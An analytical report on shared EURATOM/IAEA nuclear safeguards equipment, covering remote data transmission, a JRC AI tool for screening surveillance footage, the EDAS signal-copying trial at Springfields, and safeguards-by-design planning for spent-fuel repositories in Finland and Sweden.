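By 2014 the Commission and the IAEA had installed surveillance systems in all of Europe's larger civil nuclear facilities, according to *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues, 2014). Cameras, electronic seals and measuring devices send their data to a joint on-site network. A growing number of these networks send the data daily to servers in Luxembourg and Vienna.

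The joint networks are generally separate from the operator's computer systems. Someone who breaks into the operator's office network therefore cannot easily reach the safeguards data, and the operator does not have to worry that an attacker will reach the plant's controls through the inspectorates' connection.

Which agency receives the data first need not matter much. If the IAEA in Vienna received all its data through Euratom in Luxembourg, Euratom could delay it. But if the instruments sign and number their files, the IAEA could detect a changed file or a gap in the sequence.

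Each connection has its own security plan, with a system description, a network plan and contact details. Stronkhorst and colleagues consider human interaction the largest security risk in general. The IAEA has since simplified the route where possible by collecting data directly from cameras, radiation sensors and the computers they feed.

Operators can limit what data leaves the plant. RADAR systems could routinely transmit reports on their own condition, but they sent measurement data only with the operator's agreement, according to Swinhoe and colleagues. Operators have reason to hesitate, because daily readings from a production line could reveal how much a plant makes and when it stops. Neither inspectorate appears to publish a list of operators or states that have refused.

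The operator may be happy for reports on the equipment's condition to leave the plant, but the inspectorates have to keep the operator from reading them in transit, because the reports could reveal when a device has failed.

### What remote transmission saves

According to the IAEA, remote transmission has two main benefits. Inspectors no longer have to collect data at the plant, and technicians learn early when equipment is deteriorating. If inspectors visit every three months and a device fails at a random time between visits, the failure goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average. With daily transmission, someone could notice it the next day.

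The labour that remote transmission has saved in the EU is harder to estimate, because the IAEA's 2025 report gives neither the number of EU plants using it nor the inspection days saved. The best available figure is still the 1995 forecast that unattended instruments would cut the IAEA's effort at one mixed-oxide fuel plant by almost half. The predicted saving came from measuring the flow of material automatically and did not depend on sending the data abroad.

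Inspectorates count their effort in person-days, so their figures also miss some of the time that remote transmission saves. If it shortens a visit from eight hours to five, the visit still counts as a full person-day of inspection. The official figure falls only when a whole day at the plant becomes unnecessary.

In some places, remote data have been more valuable than the labour they save. The IAEA credits its unattended equipment and remote data collection with helping it keep track of material at plants its inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine. Extra inspectors could not have done this work at sites they could not reach.

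### An AI tool that discards 98 per cent of events

Once surveillance pictures reach Luxembourg, someone has to review them. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool called the Next Generation Model Trainer, which learns from inspectors to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. In the JRC's example, it reduced the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11.

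That is a cut of 98.4 per cent. If an inspector spends two minutes on each event, review time falls from more than 23 hours to 22 minutes. The saving could be smaller, because the 11 remaining events probably need the most thought. It would also be a saving in office time and would not reduce the number of inspection days at plants.

The JRC does not identify the plant or say how many cameras the example covers. It says the tool still spots "everything that matters" but gives no miss rate. That is the most important number for safeguards, because a tool could also reduce the workload by discarding relevant events among the 700.

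Showing that a miss rate is low takes a lot of footage. Even if all 11 remaining events were relevant and a full manual review found no others, the sample would be so small that the true miss rate could be as high as 24 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would require the tool to find about 300 relevant events without missing any. At 22 events a year, that would take more than 13 years of similar footage.

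The JRC and Euratom's inspectors may have tested the tool on much more than this one example, since the JRC describes a lengthy process of testing and validation after quick initial training on limited data. But even a large set of ordinary recordings would contain few attempts at deception, perhaps none. An operator who wanted to move a fuel container unnoticed would try to make the move look like routine maintenance, so the tests should include staged attempts to do this.

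Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU. In August 2025, the IAEA wrote that the tool "will be integrated" into the review software it has tested with Euratom, so it was not yet using the tool there. The JRC's account from May 2026 mentions only Euratom as a user.

The IAEA already has its own AI system for reviewing surveillance pictures. By mid-2025 it had authorised the system at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA describes the JRC's object-detection method as complementary, which suggests that it wants to use both.

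### Does common software remove a second opinion?

If the IAEA and Euratom use separate review programs, one may detect events that the other misses. Suppose each program misses 5 per cent of relevant events, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 events, each would miss about 50, but only two or three would be missed by both. If the two bodies use the same program with the same settings, they will both miss the same 50, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

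In practice, separate programs would not be this independent. A container behind thick shielding is difficult to detect for any program that uses the same readings. Different teams also tend to use the same scientific tools. *IRAP* (Smejkal, Angelo and colleagues, 2018) lists several established codes that the software uses, including FRAM, which works out the composition of plutonium from its gamma rays, and INCC, which analyses neutron counts. A separate IAEA program would probably use some of these codes too.

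The main argument for common software is that it can be better than what either body would develop alone. *Joint Partnership* says that more users contribute requirements and take part in development. Inspectors at more plants will also run into more of its faults. Two small teams with half the money each might produce two programs that each miss 10 per cent of events. Each inspectorate would then do worse on its own data than with the common program. Even if the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, the second opinion would help only where both inspectorates reviewed the same recordings.

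Smejkal and colleagues also stress that the analysis is based on inspectors' judgement. This is a good reply where the software only displays data, because two inspectors can look at the same graph and disagree. It is much weaker where the software selects what they see, because an inspector cannot form a second opinion about one of the 689 events that an AI tool has discarded.

The two bodies therefore have more to gain from separate detection methods than from separate databases or displays. They could keep one program for storing and showing the data but run different methods inside it. iRAP can already include analysis methods from outside developers, and the IAEA similarly plans to add the JRC's method to its own for surveillance pictures. Inspectors could then review every event that either method selected.

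Using both tools would increase the workload a little. If the JRC's tool selected 11 events and the IAEA's selected another 15, inspectors would look at 26 instead of 11, still far fewer than 700. The benefit would disappear if the developers trained both tools on the same examples, with the same inspectors deciding what was relevant. The IAEA would therefore need to choose some of its own training pictures and stage some test events without telling Euratom's developers what they were.

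## Copying an operator's own measurements: the Springfields trial

At the French enrichment plant Georges Besse II, both inspectorates rely on weights from the operator's own scales. Ordinary industrial scales send their readings unsigned, and *branching* protects these readings without a second scale. A small device on the operator's cable copies the signal, protects the copy and sends it to an inspectorate, while the original continues to the operator's computer.

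The US Department of Energy and Euratom drafted plans for such a device in 2006. Sandia National Laboratories developed it with the European Commission's energy department and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) as the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). In April 2010 the partners demonstrated a first version to Euratom and the IAEA at the JRC's site in Ispra, Italy. It copied data from a scale, a pressure sensor and a laser range finder, according to Ross, Baldwin and colleagues in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*.

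The demonstration did not settle whether an operator would allow EDAS into a plant. The first version tapped the signal with a simple splitter cable, which Thomas (2012) labels as not fail-safe in *Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. A fault in the inspector's equipment could therefore have disturbed the operator's signal.

### What each side demanded

The partners had started with the inspectors' requirements. In 2012 they worked out the operator's requirements at Springfields, a fuel plant that Westinghouse runs near Preston in north-west England. *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists five requirements for each side.

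| Who | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Accurate | The copy matches the original bit for bit |
| Inspector | Complete | The copy includes all data to and from the sensor |
| Inspector | Authentic | The data come from the agreed point, unchanged |
| Inspector | Meaningful | The inspector can interpret the data as the operator does |
| Inspector | Confidential | Third parties cannot read the copy |
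| Operator | Non-interfering | EDAS never drops, delays or alters the original signal |
| Operator | Fail-safe | The line keeps working if EDAS breaks or loses power |
| Operator | Benign | An inspector cannot use EDAS to control the sensor |
| Operator | Standard | EDAS meets the standards that apply to the instrument |
| Operator | Bypass | The operator can disconnect EDAS at any time |

The inspector also wants the data sent to the sensor, because a command can change what later readings mean. If someone instructs a scale to subtract 50 kg from every weight, the readings will still look normal, and only the command will reveal the change.

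The operator's main concern is that copying a signal must not interfere with it. If a reading is lost, the inspector loses one piece of evidence, but a disturbed signal could halt production or affect a safety system. Ross and colleagues point out that the inspectorates also need to avoid interference, since they cannot risk liability for a malfunction.

Some of the demands conflict. An operator who can disconnect EDAS at any time can make the inspector's copy incomplete. Thomas's 2012 slides also included a requirement that the operator must not know whether the inspector's branch was working. This is hard to achieve if the operator can unplug the box, and the 2013 list omits the requirement.

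### Inside the junction box

The EDAS junction box measures 9.5 by 6 by 4 cm and sits in the operator's cable, close to the sensor. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, describe the version the partners were preparing for a field trial. A weight from a scale would pass through it as follows:

1. The signal enters through one connector and leaves through another along an unbroken conductor. This path needs no power from EDAS.
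2. A side branch taps the signal through a resistor, which limits the current. If the electronics behind the resistor short-circuit, the operator's computer can still read the signal.
3. The tapped signal crosses an isolation barrier, which passes data in one direction only and has no direct electrical connection across it. A separate barrier isolates the power supply.
4. A small commercial computer groups the data into packets and adds the time to each.
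5. The computer signs each packet with a private key stored in the box.
6. It encrypts the packet so that nobody can read it on the way.
7. It sends the packet to the inspector's computer, which decrypts it, checks the signature and stores the data in a file for RADAR, Euratom's data-collection software.

The isolation addresses the operator's main worry because it should stop the box from sending anything to the scale, even if an inspector loaded malicious software into the box. The operator's engineers can test this without reading any code. They can also switch the box off, or unplug it and join the two ends of the cable, and check that the scale works as before.

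The cable to the inspector's computer may run through a building that the operator controls, so the inspector uses the signatures and the numbers on the packets to detect changes and deletions on the way.

Ross and colleagues favoured key pairs so that neither side could later disown the data. If Euratom accuses the operator of under-reporting a cylinder's weight, the operator cannot claim that Euratom invented the figure, as long as both sides are confident that nobody has copied the private key from the box.

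Inspectors also need to know that the public key belongs to the right box. In the trial design, the box created its own key pair and sent the public key to the inspector's computer when the two connected. The inspector would therefore have to record the key at installation and reject any other, as with a shared camera.

### A conflict in the laboratory tests

Sandia tested the prototypes with a simulator that sent data through the box in both directions, at 300 to 115,200 bits a second. Software compared the original with the copy byte by byte. The engineers repeated the transmission with the box removed and with its power off. They also tried to send data backwards from EDAS onto the operator's line. Some tests ran for weeks or months.

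The JRC handled electrical safety, including short circuits, voltage surges and moisture, while the Commission's energy department worked on the connection to RADAR. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the prototypes passed all the tests. The developers fixed the software bugs they found.

EDAS could still occasionally misread a bit, because it and the sensor time the signal with separate clocks that drift apart slightly. One misread bit could turn one cylinder's identity into another's, since the letters P and Q, for example, differ by a single bit in the standard computer code for text. The hardware manufacturer estimated the probability of such an error at well below 1 per cent even under the most demanding conditions, and none occurred in months of testing.

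A digital signature doesn't protect against reading errors, because EDAS signs the data after reading them, so a misread barcode would still get a valid signature. Computers on an Ethernet network detect transmission errors and send the data again, but EDAS can't make the sensor resend data without interfering with the operator's line.

The operator's demand for non-interference thus limits how far EDAS can guarantee the inspector an accurate copy. Thomas and colleagues leave the two sides to negotiate this at each plant. One remedy would be to check every copied barcode against the operator's list of cylinders, although this would miss an error that produced another valid number.

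### Nine months at Springfields

The partners first planned to hold the field trial at a Springfields station that weighed drums of uranium dioxide, but later moved it to a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave the plant. Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which fuel makers convert into oxide.

One EDAS box copied data from a barcode reader that identified the cylinders, and another copied data from a scale. The trial ran from March to November 2015 (Thomas 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*). The team could attend to the equipment in person only during Euratom's scheduled inspections, which took a few days each month.

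Over nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports that all of them matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that EDAS had not interfered with the plant.

This is good evidence that the copying worked in a real plant, though the load was light, at two or three scans a day. With no errors in 1,361 events, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 450, at 95 per cent confidence. The laboratory tests are better evidence of how the copying performs under heavy traffic.

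Thomas and colleagues do not explain the 35 extra barcode events in their summary of the trial. EDAS probably did not lose 35 weights, because its data matched the operator's records. The difference more likely came from how the plant used the two instruments. EDAS copied each weight from the terminal that controlled the scale, and this terminal sent a weight only when the plant's system requested one. Staff could therefore have scanned a cylinder without recording its weight, or scanned it twice.

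Staff could also have weighed some cylinders more than once, so 35 is only the net difference. Fifty scans without a weight and 15 repeated weighings would produce the same totals. An inspector relying on the data would need to explain each unmatched event, since it might be a harmless second scan or a cylinder that bypassed the scale.

The two sets of data are more useful together than separately. Suppose a cylinder weighs 2,900 kg when staff first scan it and 650 kg when they scan it again eleven days later. The plant has probably removed 2,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 1,520 kg of uranium. With a long enough record, inspectors could estimate how much material the plant processes and infer which cylinders are still inside.

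By contrast, a single weighing does not show whether the cylinder is arriving or leaving, or how full it is, and an inspector may not even know the cylinder's size.

The operator also has to consider what the combined data reveal. A barcode and a weight may seem harmless separately, but together they could disclose the plant's throughput. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the tests that operators may consider some of this information sensitive. An operator should therefore agree to the combination of data it shares, as well as to each instrument.

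### Faults the trial exposed

*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists several lessons from the trial and describes a new version of the box that addresses them.

| Fault in the trial version | Why it matters | Change in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| The clock was inaccurate and reset when power failed | Inspectors may match a weight with the wrong barcode | A more accurate clock with a backup battery |
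| The box could not detect an unplugged signal cable | The operator could bypass EDAS unnoticed | An alert when someone disconnects the cable |
| The box could not detect data on unused wires in the cable | The copy might be incomplete | An alert when an unused wire carries a signal |
| The cryptography needed improvement | Weak protection could let someone forge or read data | A dedicated security chip and a stronger key exchange |
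| The box had no tamper-indicating enclosure | Someone could open it and copy the private key | Sensors that trigger the destruction of the key |

The clock fault doesn't contradict Euratom's favourable verdict, because EDAS can copy a weight correctly and still attach the wrong time. But the box's signature covers the time, so an inspector could receive a validly signed record with the wrong date. The new clock should drift by less than half a second a day.

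The failure to detect a disconnected cable is more serious. The operator could unplug the EDAS box, join the two ends of the cable, weigh a cylinder and then reconnect everything. EDAS would copy nothing in the meantime, but it would keep sending regular messages that it was working. At a portal with two or three scans a day, a few hours without measurements would not look suspicious.

The new version handles this conflict sensibly, because the operator can still bypass the box at any time but the inspector finds out when it happens. The inspector can then ask for an explanation and check the cylinders that were in the plant. The operator needs a way to report genuine faults, so that honest repairs don't look like attempts to cheat.

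The developers knew about some of these weaknesses before the trial. In 2010, Ross and colleagues planned to add tamper protection to the next prototype, but the 2014 hardware paper still left it to a later phase. That paper also mentioned that EDAS could not detect a disconnected cable.

The EDAS boxes in the trial had no tamper-indicating enclosure, so the trial could not show that EDAS was secure against the operator. The boxes held the private keys and were in the operator's plant, where inspectors were absent most of the time. Someone who copied a key could have signed invented weights. Nothing suggests that anyone at Springfields did this, but the signatures alone could not have ruled it out.

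The new version is meant to destroy the key within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. It also monitors temperature and voltage, because attackers sometimes freeze a chip or disturb its power supply to extract a key. In 2016 Sandia was still testing the new prototypes. Thomas and colleagues expected that an inspectorate might also want its own vulnerability assessment before accepting EDAS.

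### What a perfect copy leaves open

EDAS protects data only from the point where it copies them. At Springfields, the partners and the operator agreed to place the EDAS box after the scale's terminal. If someone had changed the terminal's calibration so that a 2,900 kg cylinder registered as 2,880 kg, EDAS would have copied and signed the wrong weight.

Ross and colleagues therefore recommend placing the box as close to the sensor as possible and protecting the short cable between them with a tamper-indicating conduit. In the long term, they wanted manufacturers to build authentication into the instruments. Even then, the operator could put the wrong cylinder on the scale or attach one cylinder's barcode to another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, which covers unattended spent fuel measurements, says that the instrument itself must be secured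 and that its inputs may need signatures too.

The inspector also has to find out what the copied data mean. EDAS treats everything as a string of bytes, which keeps the device simple and lets it work with many instruments. But "2900" could be the weight of a full cylinder, the weight of its contents or a test message. In their 2013 paper, Thomas and colleagues give the deliberately exaggerated example of an operator whose system treats "on" as "off", so that even a bit-for-bit copy would mislead the inspector.

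The manufacturer's manual may explain the format, but it can't show how a particular plant has set up its instrument. An inspector could test the calibration and the interpretation together by placing a known weight on the scale and checking which number arrives through EDAS. The inspector would have to repeat the test from time to time, because the operator could change either one later.

Even a correct weight does not show whether a cylinder holds natural uranium, enriched uranium or something else equally heavy. *An unattended verification station for UF cylinders* describes an instrument the IAEA was exploring that would identify each cylinder and independently check the declared enrichment and the mass of uranium. Its measurements could show that an operator's declaration was wrong, whereas EDAS can only pass on readings from the operator's own equipment.

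For these reasons, Thomas's 2016 slides present EDAS as a complement to independent instruments, not a replacement for them. It could help inspectors resolve discrepancies. If a camera showed four cylinders leaving but the operator had declared three, the copied barcodes and weights might show whether one cylinder had gone out twice. If the camera failed for two days, the copied data would provide a partial record of that time.

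EDAS also makes it harder for the operator to alter past records undetected once the inspectorate has a signed copy of a weight. The operator would have to falsify the weight when it is measured, before knowing what other evidence the inspectors will collect. The false figure would also have to agree with later weighings and with the records of the plant that shipped the cylinder.

EDAS gives weaker protection than a system in which the operator must declare before seeing a measurement, because the operator owns the scale and always sees its reading first. An inspectorate cannot delay that reading, so it needs other measurements to catch an operator who adjusts declarations to match the scale's errors.

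Thomas also suggests using EDAS to share one instrument between two inspectorates. For example, Euratom could own a detector and let the IAEA attach a box that made a signed copy of the detector's readings. The IAEA could then get the data without relying on Euratom to forward it or risking disturbance to Euratom's detector. The IAEA would still need evidence that the detector itself was genuine and correctly calibrated.

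Thomas also proposes connecting EDAS to the port through which technicians configure a safeguards instrument, so that it could record changes to the instrument's settings or software. If one inspectorate serviced a shared instrument while the other was absent, the absent inspectorate would know from the record what to check, as long as the technician could not make changes by another route. The recording would not prevent a harmful change. The Springfields trial tested neither proposal.

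### Plans for a product

Hymel and Thomas put the cost of parts for one new box at about $366 if Sandia made ten, compared with about $267 for the trial version. So better timekeeping and security added roughly $100. These figures leave out assembly, the inspector's computer and any vulnerability assessment, and an inspectorate would also have to pay for installation and maintenance.

The IAEA was interested in the technology, and its research plan for 2012–2023 gave high urgency to secure, minimally intrusive ways of using operators' systems (Thomas and Hymel 2016, in *AS41*). By December 2016, a commercial company was evaluating EDAS under a test licence, and Sandia hoped a manufacturing licence would follow.

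Sandia released a second version of the software in 2017. A US patent on the method, Thomas, Hymel and Baldwin's *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods* (2020), followed that September. None of these records mentions a finished product or an inspectorate using EDAS routinely. The trial site is no longer an obvious place for Euratom to continue the work, because the United Kingdom has since left Euratom.

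It is unclear from the records why EDAS apparently went no further. Cost may be part of the reason, even though the parts for a hundred boxes would cost less than $40,000. That figure suggests a small market for a manufacturer that has to support the product for years. The new version also worked only with RS-232, an old standard for serial cables. Sandia expected extending it to other standards to be simple, but each new connection would need new tests to convince operators that EDAS could not disturb their instruments.

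## Planning shared equipment for spent-fuel burial in Finland and Sweden

At Springfields, engineers had to fit EDAS to cables already in use at a working plant. In Finland, the IAEA and Euratom planned their equipment for a spent-fuel burial site before the plant was built, an approach called *safeguards by design*.

The site is at Olkiluoto, near a nuclear power plant on the southwestern coast. Posiva, owned by the Finnish power companies TVO and Fortum, will load spent fuel assemblies into copper canisters at an encapsulation plant, weld the canisters shut and lower them down a shaft. Vehicles will place each canister in its own hole in the bedrock, more than 400 metres underground, and workers will then fill in the tunnels.

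### The last chance to measure

If inspectors lose track of fuel in an ordinary storage pond, they can measure it again. Once Posiva welds a canister shut, they can no longer see the assemblies, and once it fills in the tunnel, they can't reach the canister without digging. They therefore need a reliable last measurement, followed by continuity of knowledge, which means an unbroken record that the canister still holds the fuel they measured.

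This evidence has to satisfy the IAEA, Euratom and Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK. Each must be able to draw independent conclusions while disturbing the burial process as little as possible, according to *Achieving Safeguards Objectives For The Encapsulation Plant And Geological Repository In Finland* (Ames, Barroso Junior and colleagues, 2021).

Sweden's central spent-fuel store held about 33,000 assemblies in March 2017, containing 61 tonnes of plutonium (ESARDA, 2018). That is about 1.85 kg per assembly, so five average assemblies contain more than the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

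The IAEA wants inspectors to check whether part of an assembly is missing before the fuel goes somewhere hard to reach. In the same bulletin, Okko and colleagues at STUK write that no method then available could reliably detect the removal of less than half of an assembly's fuel rods. Someone could have obtained just over 8 kg of plutonium by taking 49 per cent of the rods from each of nine average assemblies.

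STUK and its partners therefore developed two measurements that work together, which Rimppi (2025), in *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland*, describes:

- **Passive gamma emission tomography (PGET)** records gamma rays from many angles, and software turns them into a cross-section of the assembly. A missing rod or a non-radioactive dummy leaves a gap in the picture. In the 2017 tests, a measurement took about five minutes.
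- **Passive neutron albedo reactivity (PNAR)** counts neutrons with and without a cadmium liner around the assembly. Without the liner, some neutrons bounce back into the fuel and split more atoms. The liner suppresses this effect, so the count drops noticeably only if the assembly contains fissile material.

PGET can locate a missing rod, but the gamma rays it records come mainly from caesium, a waste product, rather than plutonium. PNAR easily detects whether fissile material is present, but Rimppi writes that measuring the amount is harder.

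### What the partners agreed for Olkiluoto

Planning for the site had begun by 1999, when Honkamaa and Kukkola described the future plant in *Description of Finnish Spent Fuel Encapsulation Plant and Encapsulation Process*, written for Finland's IAEA support programme. The IAEA started a dedicated project in 2012. *Safeguards by Design at the Encapsulation Plant in Finland* (Ingegneri, Zein and colleagues, 2014) explained how the IAEA and Euratom were defining technical requirements for the building's design. They wanted these in place before Posiva received its construction licence, which the government granted in November 2015.

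The plans place equipment along the fuel's route. *Potential SG equipment infrastructure for the Geological Repository in Finland* proposes supplementing cameras and seals with radiation monitors at every opening into the repository. It also proposes the ventilation monitor listed in the table.

| Place | Equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before transfer to the encapsulation plant | PGET and PNAR | Last measurement of each assembly |
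| Route through the encapsulation plant | Cameras, seals and radiation detectors | Continuity of knowledge |
| Every opening into the repository | Cameras, seals and radiation monitors | Account for everything that goes in or out |
| Repository ventilation (proposed) | Krypton-85 monitor | Detect a gas that escapes if someone reprocesses fuel underground |
| Surrounding rock | Seismic sensors | Detect undeclared blasting |

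As the fuel moves, the instruments will send their data to Euratom and IAEA headquarters for processing, according to Murtezi, Zein and colleagues (2023) in *Remote Near Real-Time Data Analysis and Decision-Making in EPGR Safeguards*. Software will compare the data with Posiva's declared activities and prompt inspectors to act only at key decision points. The software will then notify both inspectorates, STUK and Posiva that the data match, Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation*. They must receive this notice before each irreversible step, such as welding a canister or placing it in the bedrock.

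The published descriptions do not settle whether STUK will receive the raw data or only the result.

The partners do not appear to have published who owns, pays for or repairs each instrument. The facility attachment, the agreement between the IAEA and Euratom on how they inspect a particular plant, is a natural place to record this. They were still negotiating it in 2018, in consultation with STUK and Posiva. Its terms on repairs will matter more than usual, because a camera failure during loading could leave a gap in the record that nobody can fill after burial.

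STUK needs less of this equipment than the IAEA and Euratom, which lack its presence at the site. Okko and colleagues write that STUK has direct access and, counting its safety staff, has someone there practically all the time. It also follows Posiva's daily work plans.

Some equipment useful for safeguards was there for other reasons. Lahti and Mustonen report in *Implementation of Safety, Security and Safeguards in the Finnish Encapsulation plant* that Posiva uses seismic monitoring for safety and security as well as safeguards. Posiva also records groundwater pressure every hour in more than 200 sections of deep drillholes. The ESARDA bulletin suggests that these readings could reveal secret tunnelling, even by a drilling machine too quiet for the seismic sensors to detect reliably. Water leaking into the new tunnel would lower the pressure nearby, although the readings could not locate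 the tunnel precisely.

Swedish regulators are less convinced that this kind of continuous monitoring is worthwhile. In the same bulletin, af Ekenstam and colleagues argue that inspectors can rule out secret excavation through periodic visits, satellite images and the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA. Their argument is strongest where an inspectorate would have to buy a new seismic network. At Olkiluoto, the operator already collects the data, so the inspectorates would mainly pay for analysis and some assurance that the data are genuine.

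### A licence without a start date

By October 2025, technicians had installed most of the safeguards equipment and Posiva had completed a trial run of the encapsulation plant, according to Rimppi. World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026) reports that workers began drilling the first canister hole on 26 August 2026.

The Finnish government granted the world's first operating licence for the final disposal of spent fuel on 22 October, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year until the 2120s.

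Posiva cannot start operating the repository until STUK carries out another inspection. In August, Posiva's chief executive hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). But the company gave no detailed schedule after receiving the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The shared system therefore has no operating record yet, and the case for it rests on planning, measurement campaigns and trial runs.

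### Following one assembly through a Swedish-type plant

Sweden's waste company, SKB, has designed a larger operation. It wants to build its encapsulation plant next to the central store at Oskarshamn and ship the canisters to a repository at Forsmark, about 360 km north. Each canister would hold 12 assemblies from a boiling-water reactor or four larger ones from a pressurised-water reactor. The plant would fill one canister each working day, or about 150 a year.

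In 2019, Finch and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories examined how the IAEA could use the operator's equipment at such a plant. The plant's cranes, hoists and automated transporters could record what they carry and where they take it. The team proposed combining data on weight and direction of movement to follow each assembly until it leaves in a canister.

| Step | Operator's equipment | What the readings could show |
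|---|---|---|
| From the storage pool to the last measurement | Hoist | Which position the assembly left, and its weight |
| From the measurement to the handling cell | Hoist and transfer cassette | Whether anything joined or left the batch |
| From drying to the canister | Crane | The weight of each assembly and the direction of each lift |
| Lidding, welding, testing and cleaning | Automated transporter | The weight and route of the loaded canister |
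| To the shipping area | Transfer vehicle | Whether the same canister leaves the plant |

The weight recorded by the crane that lowers an assembly into the canister could expose a substitution. As an illustration, suppose an assembly weighs 300 kg when dry and the crane is accurate to within 3 kg. If someone in the handling cell swapped the assembly for a 270 kg steel dummy after the last measurement, the crane would record a 30 kg shortfall, ten times its possible error.

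Weighing the canister on the transporter would probably not reveal the swap. If the canister weighs 21,000 kg empty, it should weigh 24,600 kg with 12 assemblies inside. A measurement accurate to within 0.5 per cent could be off by 123 kg, which is too much to detect a 30 kg difference. It could still reveal an empty slot, which would make the canister 300 kg too light.

A better dummy, weighing exactly 300 kg, would pass any weight check. But the real assembly would still have to be moved elsewhere. If someone used the same crane to remove it, the crane's record would show a 300 kg load moving away from the canister line, followed by an extra lift to bring in the dummy. Normal loading would show only 12 loaded lifts towards the canister, so at least one movement would be unexplained.

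This works only if the crane is the only way to move an assembly. Someone with a second lifting device could make the swap without creating a record, so inspectors would still need cameras and radiation detectors in the cell.

The software also has to account for buoyancy. An assembly that displaces 35 litres of water would register only about 265 kg on a hoist in the pool, roughly 35 kg less than its dry weight. If the software compared those two weights, it would raise a false alarm, because the difference is larger than the 30 kg by which the lighter dummy falls short.

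Finch and colleagues analysed a design but did not run a trial. They gave no weights or detection thresholds, so how well real cranes would perform is still unknown. The IAEA would also need to protect the readings, since they would come from the operator. Finch and colleagues list EDAS, the signal-copying system tested at Springfields, among the existing tools that might help.

The Swedish regulators had independently suggested a similar check. If cameras or seals failed between the last measurement and the closing of the canister, an automatic station could weigh each assembly, check it for gamma rays and read its identification number. The crane readings might miss a swap for another spent assembly of the same weight, but the identification number could help expose it.

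### Designing early or adding equipment later

Marko Hämäläinen, head of STUK's nuclear materials safeguards section, says early planning at Olkiluoto has reduced the need for later alterations and saved resources for all four parties. Lam Redondo quotes him in *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but it comes from one of those parties, and there is no identical plant built without early planning to compare Olkiluoto with.

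Planning cable routes before construction could save money. Suppose an empty duct through a thick wall costs €2,000 while builders are pouring the concrete, but drilling one later costs €100,000. Installing the duct early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 2 per cent. Drilling later may also require the operator to stop work and clear radioactive material from the area.

Early planning can also reserve space for a tamper-indicating enclosure and a camera position that covers the whole transfer route. In a white paper reflecting a vision it shares with STUK, the Belgian regulator FANC (2022) warns that existing structures can limit the available safeguards strategies.

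The paper adds that a solution tailored to an existing design may no longer fit if designers later change the plant for safety or security reasons. Starting early does not prevent such changes. Posiva was still optimising its design in 2018, and it can't fix the repository's layout in advance because it may encounter unexpected rock conditions. The partners therefore have to keep talking throughout construction, which takes staff time that a comparison of equipment costs would leave out.

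Delay is another risk. Lahti and Mustonen expected technicians to install the instruments around 2023 and Posiva to start operating in 2024. Most of the equipment was in place by October 2025, but the plant has not opened yet, so the equipment is already ageing.

Ingegneri and colleagues recognised that both the instruments and the process would change over a century. Engineers expected the technology in the IAEA's present camera to last about 18 years, so the repository could go through five or six generations of cameras in that time. It therefore makes sense to standardise the parts that are hard to change, such as ducts, power supplies and mounting points, and leave the choice of camera open.

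### Objections from operators and inspectors

An operator's most obvious worry is that the inspectorates could stop production. In Finland, Posiva will run the transfer process continuously for several days at a time, and Murtezi and colleagues describe the inspectorates' approvals as time-critical. According to Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone, an earlier version of the IAEA's software could notify the operator in less than two hours. That wait might be acceptable if staff can use it to prepare the next canister.

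False alarms could be more disruptive. If each canister needs two approvals and 1 per cent of approvals fail for harmless reasons, Posiva would face about one unnecessary stop a year, and the busier Swedish plant about three. The partners have analysed fallback options for when approval is not possible. Posiva will want these to be quick, while the inspectorates need to ensure that no one can use an equipment failure to avoid a check.

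The parties also have reasons to measure at different points. SKB has to measure every assembly for safety anyway, and would rather do so early, when it can still easily reject an unsuitable one. The Swedish regulators presume that the IAEA and Euratom would prefer to measure just before the canister lid goes on, because this leaves less time for a substitution. Two separate stations would take space and time in a plant that handles up to 12 assemblies a day. One shared early measurement, with cameras and a simple weight and identity check before loading, looks like a reasonable compromise if SKB's measurement is good enough for the inspectorates.

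Operators may also hesitate to connect safeguards equipment to a crane that lifts spent fuel. FANC recommends physically separating such equipment from other plant systems, which seems to conflict with Sandia's proposal. A one-way copy of the crane's signal would largely resolve this if tests show that it cannot affect the crane. Commercial secrecy should be less of a problem than at a fuel factory, since Finch and colleagues consider data on weights and movements unlikely to be sensitive. The operator may still want to keep shipment times confidential for security reasons.

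The main difficulty for inspectors is relying on the company they are inspecting. The Swedish regulators want seals that plant employees can attach and remove, because canisters would leave at least every two weeks for more than 40 years, and sending an inspector each time would be expensive. But an employee could deliberately attach a seal badly. A camera and an electronic seal that records the time would make this harder, and inspectors could check some shipments without warning.

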